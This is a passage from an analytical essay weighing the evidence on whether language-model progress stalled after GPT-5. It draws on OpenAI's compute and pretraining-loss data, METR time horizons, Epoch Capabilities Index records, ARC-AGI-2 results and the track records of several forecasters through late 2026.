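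OpenAI also didn't have enough chips for a training run as large as the name GPT-5 implied. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that the company had about 500,000 graphics chips at the start of 2025. It had reportedly trained GPT-4 on 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. An H100 is about three times as good as an A100, so a run a hundred times larger would have needed some 800,000 H100s for about as long. Even a smaller run of 10^27 FLOP would have taken at least 200,000 chips, and probably closer to half of OpenAI's total, for three months. Josh You said this "would be pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI also needed those chips for experiments and for answering users. By one estimate, answering users took 44% of its compute.

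A smaller model also saves money every time someone uses it. Producing one token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a model with ten times as many active parameters costs roughly ten times as much per answer. OpenAI pays for training once but for answers continually, and ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users. Epoch AI wasn't sure how much this mattered, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then distilled it by training a smaller model to imitate it.

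OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development was still set to rise, from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5. Most of that compute went to experiments, which the estimates of training compute leave out. OpenAI was still scaling in the sense of using more compute to develop each new model, but GPT-5 was a step backwards in the size of the final training run, which is what the GPT numbers had stood for.

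### What GPT-4.5's reception implied

Someone who holds the plateau view could accept all of this and still argue that companies don't usually abandon a method that is working. OpenAI had tried a bigger pretraining run with GPT-4.5. You believes the company thought GPT-4.5 was worse at programming than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, an unofficial name for Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and saw this as "a big disaster". Epoch AI estimates that the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet was trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a fraction of GPT-4.5's compute.

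This reply has some force. If bigger runs had been producing large gains, OpenAI would have been more likely to find the chips and time for another, so its decision to go smaller is evidence of weaker returns. The chip shortage explains why there was no run of 10^27 FLOP, but it doesn't explain as well why OpenAI built its flagship on something smaller than a model it already had. The disagreement over GPT-4.5's compute may be further evidence of weaker returns. Estimating compute from benchmark scores assumes that a model got the usual benefit from its training, so it would underestimate the compute of a model that got less. With a typical error of 2.2, though, the gap could also be chance.

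But OpenAI's choice shows only that pretraining had become a worse buy than post-training. Both GPT-4.5 and o1 improved on GPT-4o, which makes them a useful comparison:

- GPT-4.5 used perhaps 3 to 15 times GPT-4o's compute, going by the estimates of its chips, and scored 8.5 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- o1 was probably GPT-4o with more post-training. Epoch AI assumes that this added between 1% and 30% to the compute, and o1 scored 13.6 points higher.

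The larger pretraining run produced a better model, but a far cheaper method produced an even better one. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, made much the same argument when he wrote that "pre-training isn't dead, it's just waiting for reasoning to catch up".

xAI's models are better evidence for the plateau view than GPT-5 is. Epoch AI puts Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, or 22 times GPT-4's compute, and rates this among its more precise estimates. Grok 4 had more pretraining than any other model at the time, according to Transformer, but testers didn't find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University thought that xAI had tried to "brute force" its way to a result. On his account, the other companies kept up because they had better algorithms. The Grok models do show that compute alone was not enough to pull ahead. Judging what it bought xAI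 would require a smaller model trained by the same methods, and comparisons with Claude or GPT-5 can't supply that.

### GPT-6 and the return to larger runs

In September 2025 Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Scaling up post-training had taken little extra compute because it started out so small. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, a stage that begins at 1% of pretraining compute would match pretraining after eight months, and tripling it would then take about as much extra compute as tripling pretraining. OpenAI was also about to get many more chips. Epoch AI warned that a shortage of good text or practice tasks could still limit training, and Josh You didn't expect a pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027.

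OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company said it had trained the model in its largest run yet, using more than 100,000 graphics chips at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia said the chips were from its Grace Blackwell generation and that 400,000 would follow.

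OpenAI hasn't said how long the run took, but it would not have needed long to pass GPT-4.5. Each of these chips can do about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 100,000 of them do 10^20 a second between them, which gives these times:

| Total compute | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 12 days |
| 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP (the top of the range for GPT-4.5) | 66 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 116 days |

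Epoch AI's forecast was therefore almost certainly right. It's harder to tell whether You's forecast was right, because he was talking only about pretraining and OpenAI hasn't said how much of the run was pretraining. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman declined to discuss Astra's size or architecture when asked whether it came from a new pretraining run, and said that a lot of the compute went into safety and alignment.

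Astra doesn't isolate the effect of larger pretraining either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", so nobody outside the company can say which of them produced the improvement. The size of the improvement also depends on the test. Astra solved almost three times as many tasks as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on one science benchmark, but scored only 0.3 points higher on Artificial Analysis's broad index.

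### What the loss curves show

For a long time, outsiders had little besides the companies' assurances to judge whether pretraining was still improving. In the spring of 2026, Brockman said in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the debate about how far text models could go was over and that "it is going to go to AGI", though as OpenAI's president he had an obvious interest in saying so.

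Much better evidence came on 22 November, when OpenAI's chief scientist, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published the loss of the company's pretrained models going back to GPT-3.5, which he called log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the negative logarithm of that probability is the score for that word. The loss is the average score over every token in a text. Because it is measured before reinforcement learning, it shows the effect of pretraining alone, whereas benchmark scores combine the effects of both stages.

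According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI gave these values:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing breakthroughs in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |

The last column is e raised to the power of minus the loss. The loss fell almost twice as much from GPT-4 to the mathematics model as it did from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

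Hardly any of that fall had happened when GPT-5 launched. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out four months after GPT-5. He concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. This is the most direct evidence that GPT-5 did not test larger pretraining runs. It also makes the billion-dollar version of GPT-5 less likely, since over 20 times GPT-4's pretraining compute should have lowered the loss noticeably.

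GPT-4.5 looks better on this chart than it did in its reviews. Its loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5, a model from 2026. The larger training run had therefore made the model better at predicting text, as scaling laws imply it should. OpenAI was disappointed that this improvement didn't lead to a product that could compete with cheaper reasoning models.

Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Up to early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and from February 2026 it fell by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. This is hard to reconcile with LeCun's statement in August 2025 that models trained purely on text had entered a phase of diminishing returns, at least if he meant that the phase would last.

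There are reasons to be careful with these numbers. The whole chart has 13 released models, and the second line covers less than a year. OpenAI measured the loss on a small set of text from its own codebase, so some of the fall could come from putting more code into the training data. Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz doubted but couldn't rule out. OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if OpenAI didn't correct for the change, the flat stretch may hide some progress. Tokenization could explain the steep fall in 2026 only if OpenAI had changed it again.

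A falling loss also doesn't prove that larger runs were the reason, because better data and methods lower it too. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using every combination of each year's published methods and public data sets from 2019 to 2025. The newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and the newer methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two multiply, a developer in 2025 could match a 2019 result with about 1/44 of the compute. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, about five million times less than GPT-5, and they scored the models on fairly easy questions, so the exact factors may not hold for the big companies.

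Something similar seems to hold for Anthropic. Jared Kaplan, whose team at OpenAI published the original scaling laws, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he answered Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. But most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Anthropic was among the leaders that year, though most of its models had probably taken less compute to train than GPT-4.5.

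The plateau view was therefore wrong that pretraining would bring little further improvement, but it may have been right that size alone would no longer produce leaps like the one to GPT-4. Testing this would require plotting each model's loss against its training compute instead of its release date. Raschka wrote that he would still love to see OpenAI's data plotted that way.

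## Did progress slow after August 2025?

A lower loss matters to users only if the models can do more. The four readings of GPT-5 implied different things about what models could do by December 2026. If language models had stalled, or were about to, the best scores would have flattened, and models would still have failed at hard problems of an unfamiliar kind. People who thought most of GPT-5's gains had arrived early would have expected more small steps that added up to the earlier pace of about ten points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and a doubling of METR's time horizon about every six months. Greenblatt expected a doubling every 170 days and no sudden acceleration. The view that launch errors had hidden a good model implied nothing about later models, so later results can't confirm or refute it.

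### Time horizons

METR switched from its original tasks to a larger suite in January 2026, which raised GPT-5's horizon from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 23 minutes, according to Epoch AI's listing. Comparing GPT-5's old figure with a later model's new one overstates progress by more than half a doubling. The table therefore compares models only within the same suite.

| From GPT-5 to | Suite | 50% time horizon | Days between releases | Implied doubling time |
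|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (19 November 2025) | Original | 2 h 17 min → 2 h 42 min | 104 | 430 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (24 November 2025) | Original | 2 h 17 min → 4 h 50 min | 109 | 101 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (5 February 2026) | January 2026 | 3 h 23 min → about 12 h | 182 | 100 days |

The first row looks like a plateau, because OpenAI's new coding model had a horizon only 18% longer than GPT-5's after more than three months. Five days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and the implied doubling time fell from 430 days to 101. METR's David Rein discussed Opus 4.5's horizon in AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview. Neither doubling time is strong evidence about the pace of progress, because two releases this close together can differ for many reasons. The 101-day figure also depends on which horizon estimates are compared. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works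 at METR, rounds Opus 4.5's horizon to about five hours, which would imply a doubling time of about 190 days when compared with GPT-5's figure on the larger suite.

Six months is a better interval for testing Greenblatt's forecast. If GPT-5's horizon was h₀ and it doubles every 170 days, the horizon after t days is

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/170)

Opus 4.6 came out 182 days after GPT-5, so the formula gives 3 hours 23 minutes × 2.1, or about 7 hours. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the measured value was about 12 hours, about 1.7 times what Greenblatt's trend implied. Greenblatt wrote for Redwood Research that he had once thought an 8-hour horizon plausible for August 2025. The leading model reached that horizon about six months late.

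But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. If GPT-5's figure is held fixed, that range is consistent with doubling times from 42 to 281 days. It includes Greenblatt's 7 hours and the 6.2 hours that METR's historical average doubling time of 210 days would give, but it excludes a complete stall at GPT-5's level. Opus 4.6's result was good evidence against a recent stall but poor evidence against a sudden acceleration, the opposite of GPT-5's result.

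The interval is so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. Cotra warned that there were few of the longest tasks, and that METR had often estimated how long they would take a person instead of timing someone. Nguyen and Fithian found that 29% of the 228 tasks relied on an expert's estimate. Choices in the analysis also affected recent models' horizons more. The correction that METR (2026) made in March lowered them by up to 20% but affected earlier models less.

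In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its graph and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. This was the last model in the series, and for the next six months nobody could tell from the graph whether progress was continuing. The tasks had become too easy for the best models, which hardly suggests that those models had stalled.

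METR published a new version on 20 November 2026, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presented results for public models on tasks relevant to AI research, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon still doubles about every 3.6 months.

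A rough check gives the same pace. GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour horizon is about 12 times GPT-5's horizon on the January 2026 suite, or 3.6 doublings. Astra came out 392 days after GPT-5, so the horizon doubled about every 110 days, or 3.6 months. This comparison mixes two suites, so the close match is partly luck. At Greenblatt's doubling time of 170 days, the horizon would have reached about 17 hours by then.

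Reanalyses of METR's data support the growth rate more than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger programmers, which would make those tasks look shorter than they should and make the doubling time wrong too.

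Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability from its successes and failures, without converting the result into the time tasks take humans. After rescaling, the curve was almost identical to METR's, so the growth is unlikely to result from measuring ability in human time. An exponential curve could still be the early part of an S-shaped one, as Greenblatt had accepted. METR doesn't fit an S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of slowing, and until growth slows, tiny changes in the data would change the predicted ceiling enormously.

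### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI sets the ECI scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. It fitted a straight line to the 13 reasoning models that set a record between September 2024 and June 2026, and found that the best score rose by 14 points a year. For the non-reasoning models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, the figure was 6. The table compares the records since GPT-5 with the line for reasoning models. The score for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*.

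| Date | Record holder | ECI | Trend line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 152.4 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 154.1 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 155.0 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 157.1 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 158.2 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 160.1 |
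| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 162.0 |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 165.3 |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 167.9 |

GPT-5 falls almost exactly on the trend line, partly because it is one of the 13 models Epoch AI used to fit that line. But even without the fitted line, the record score rose at nearly the same rate before and after GPT-5. It rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5, and by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.

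The claim that progress had plateaued looked most plausible in the autumn of 2025. The record ECI score rose by only 0.3 points in the 103 days between the releases of GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. METR's figure for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max dates from the same weeks. In mid-November, both measures gave support for a stall, but by mid-December the ECI was back on its trend line.

The last two rows are a fairer test of the trend, because Epoch AI fitted the line before those models came out. For early November 2026, Epoch AI projected a record of about 168, with a 90% prediction interval from roughly 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 scored at the top of that range. It scored 24 points higher than GPT-5 had 15 months earlier. A gain of the same size took 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

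One result at the edge of an interval isn't enough to establish a new acceleration. The scores also change as Epoch AI adds results. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives that model a score of 166, while Epoch AI's November newsletter gave it 169. If Fable 5.2's score were three points too high, the pace since GPT-5 would be almost 17 points a year instead of 19, still well above the ten points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

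### ARC-AGI-2

The largest change in percentage points was on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. GPT-5 had solved 9.9% of them. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved 95.8%, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

The 86-point gain exaggerates the underlying progress, for the same reason GPT-4's leap on HumanEval did. Companies also had more than a year to prepare models for a well-known format. With a score of 95.8%, the test is now nearly saturated.

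The result is still awkward for Marcus's argument about problems unlike the training data. Each ARC puzzle has its own rule, which the solver has to work out from a few examples, so memorised answers help little. A model could have practised on thousands of similar puzzles, which some critics would say makes the test puzzles familiar. But if practice can make a new rule familiar, more training can push back the limit Marcus described.

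### Results outside benchmarks

Programmers noticed a shift in coding agents from November 2025, around the time Claude Opus 4.5 came out. These agents work through a job on their own, running and correcting their code, so a longer time horizon lets people hand over more of a project. By 2026, Greenblatt was writing that AI could often complete massive software tasks if the results were easy to check.

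The change was more dramatic in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

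Alpöge guided the approach, so the model did not work alone from a single prompt. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The answer could not have been in the training data because nobody had found it yet. Like the ARC result, the proof is evidence against the idea that language models can only rearrange solutions they have seen. It is much weaker evidence against Newport's narrower point that the gains were concentrated in fields like mathematics and programming.

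According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR also estimated that progress inside Anthropic was about twice as fast as the company's historical rate, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone, presumably by calculating 2^0.8.

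Outsiders can't properly check the estimate because METR published its study with heavy redactions. Ramez Naam, a technology writer who doubts the fastest forecasts, complains that Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence. But even the bottom of METR's range would mean that progress at Anthropic had sped up.

### How the forecasters fared

Greenblatt was right that the trend would continue and, for about the first ten months, that it would not accelerate sharply on the ECI. He was too cautious about time horizons. A doubling time of 110 days is about a third shorter than his 170 and close to the 96 days of his faster scenario, in which models would reliably complete month-long tasks by the start of 2028.

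In 2026, he raised his odds of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, more than reversing the cut he had made after GPT-5. The cut was reasonable given the evidence he had, but the next few rounds of releases contradicted it.

Wildeford's forecast for GPT-5 itself was good. He also made a stronger claim, that the lack of a large jump in the model's capabilities ruled out very rapid gains from reinforcement learning. That claim looks weaker now, at least if a twelvefold increase in the horizon within 13 months counts as very rapid. He could reply that he was talking about 2025, and that the ECI rose in a nearly straight line until the summer of 2026. His median date for AGI was 2033, so it is too early to judge that forecast.

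Cotra's forecasts, made in January 2026, five months after GPT-5's launch, were also too cautious. Her median forecast for the best time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave a 20% chance that it would exceed 40. Opus 4.6 reached about half her median within weeks, and she wrote in March that her software forecasts "already feel much too conservative". If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about a working week, or 40 hours, the best horizon had reached the top of her range by September.

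The largest change came from people who had always expected very fast progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had until recently given a 50% chance that AI would replace all of a company's human researchers before 2029. After METR's report on Anthropic, he, Lifland and their co-authors all forecast that this would probably happen in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed it down. They wrote quickly and acknowledged that their modelling might contain errors. Their forecast depends heavily on the one redacted study, and it may prove as premature as the August 2025 claim that progress was slowing.

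### What survives of the plateau view

On every measure above, Marcus and Newport were wrong that language models had stalled. Parts of their argument have held up better, including the claim that progress from the old way of improving models had slowed. Epoch AI's line for non-reasoning models rises slowly, reaching only about 146 when extended to November 2026. If nothing had replaced the old method, the best model would now be slightly worse than GPT-5.

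It is harder to say how much of the difference came from reasoning and reinforcement learning. Epoch AI counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so any improvement in pretraining since then also makes the trend for reasoning models steeper. The evidence on timing is also mixed. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the best score grew nearly twice as fast from April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by about 40% in October 2024, which fits o1's release better. Reasoning was probably the main cause of the faster progress up to the end of 2025, while OpenAI's pretraining loss was barely falling, but after that both pretraining and reinforcement learning were improving.

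People who never use a reasoning model have seen much less of this. GPT-5.5 Instant, the fast ChatGPT model that OpenAI released in May 2026, scores 143.6 on the ECI, while the full GPT-5.5, released 12 days earlier, scores 158.7. The fast model scores below both GPT-5 and o3, which came out in April 2025. It scores 14 points above the last version of GPT-4o, so the free product had improved a good deal, but people who judged the field by quick answers in May 2026 saw a level that the best models had passed more than a year earlier.

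Some evidence now also supports Newport's complaint that the gains were narrow. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's account of the tasks in METR's update that call for judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such work because success is hard to check. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

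These results show a weakness in judgment, but a single round of tests can't show a plateau, which would mean that newer models do no better than older ones. It would be useful to know how GPT-5 does at the same tasks.

AI ability is uneven even among tasks with checkable answers. Lee breaks the ECI down by subject and finds that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

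The most serious challenge to the measures themselves comes from AI companies' data on their own employees' use of AI. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates of METR's 80% time horizon with data of this kind published by OpenAI and Google. The estimate for the best models at the start of September 2026 was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). A year earlier, METR had given GPT-5 an 80% horizon of 26 minutes on its benchmark.

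The gap is probably smaller than it looks. Naam estimated the 26.7 hours by converting ECI scores into time horizons rather than measuring it directly, and small errors in such a conversion grow quickly at the top of the scale. When he compared the same models on both sides, the ratios fell to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. Naam also discusses the objection that real work includes tasks nobody could complete as described. If missing information or contradictory instructions made a quarter of the tasks of every length impossible, no model could succeed more than 75% of the time, so no model would have an 80% horizon, however capable it was.

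A ratio of 33 is still very large, but METR's description of its tasks explains part of it. The tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people METR timed were skilled but new to the material, like a contractor on the first day, and someone who already knew the project would often have finished sooner. Models also do worse on messier tasks, and METR's studies of code had shown that they do worse when people judge the whole result.

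For the question of pace, Naam's more important finding is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's graph implied. This finding covers only four months at one company, and employees may hand over harder work as models improve, which would hold down the success rate. But if the difference lasts, the models' usefulness in ordinary jobs will have grown much more slowly since GPT-5 than their benchmark scores.
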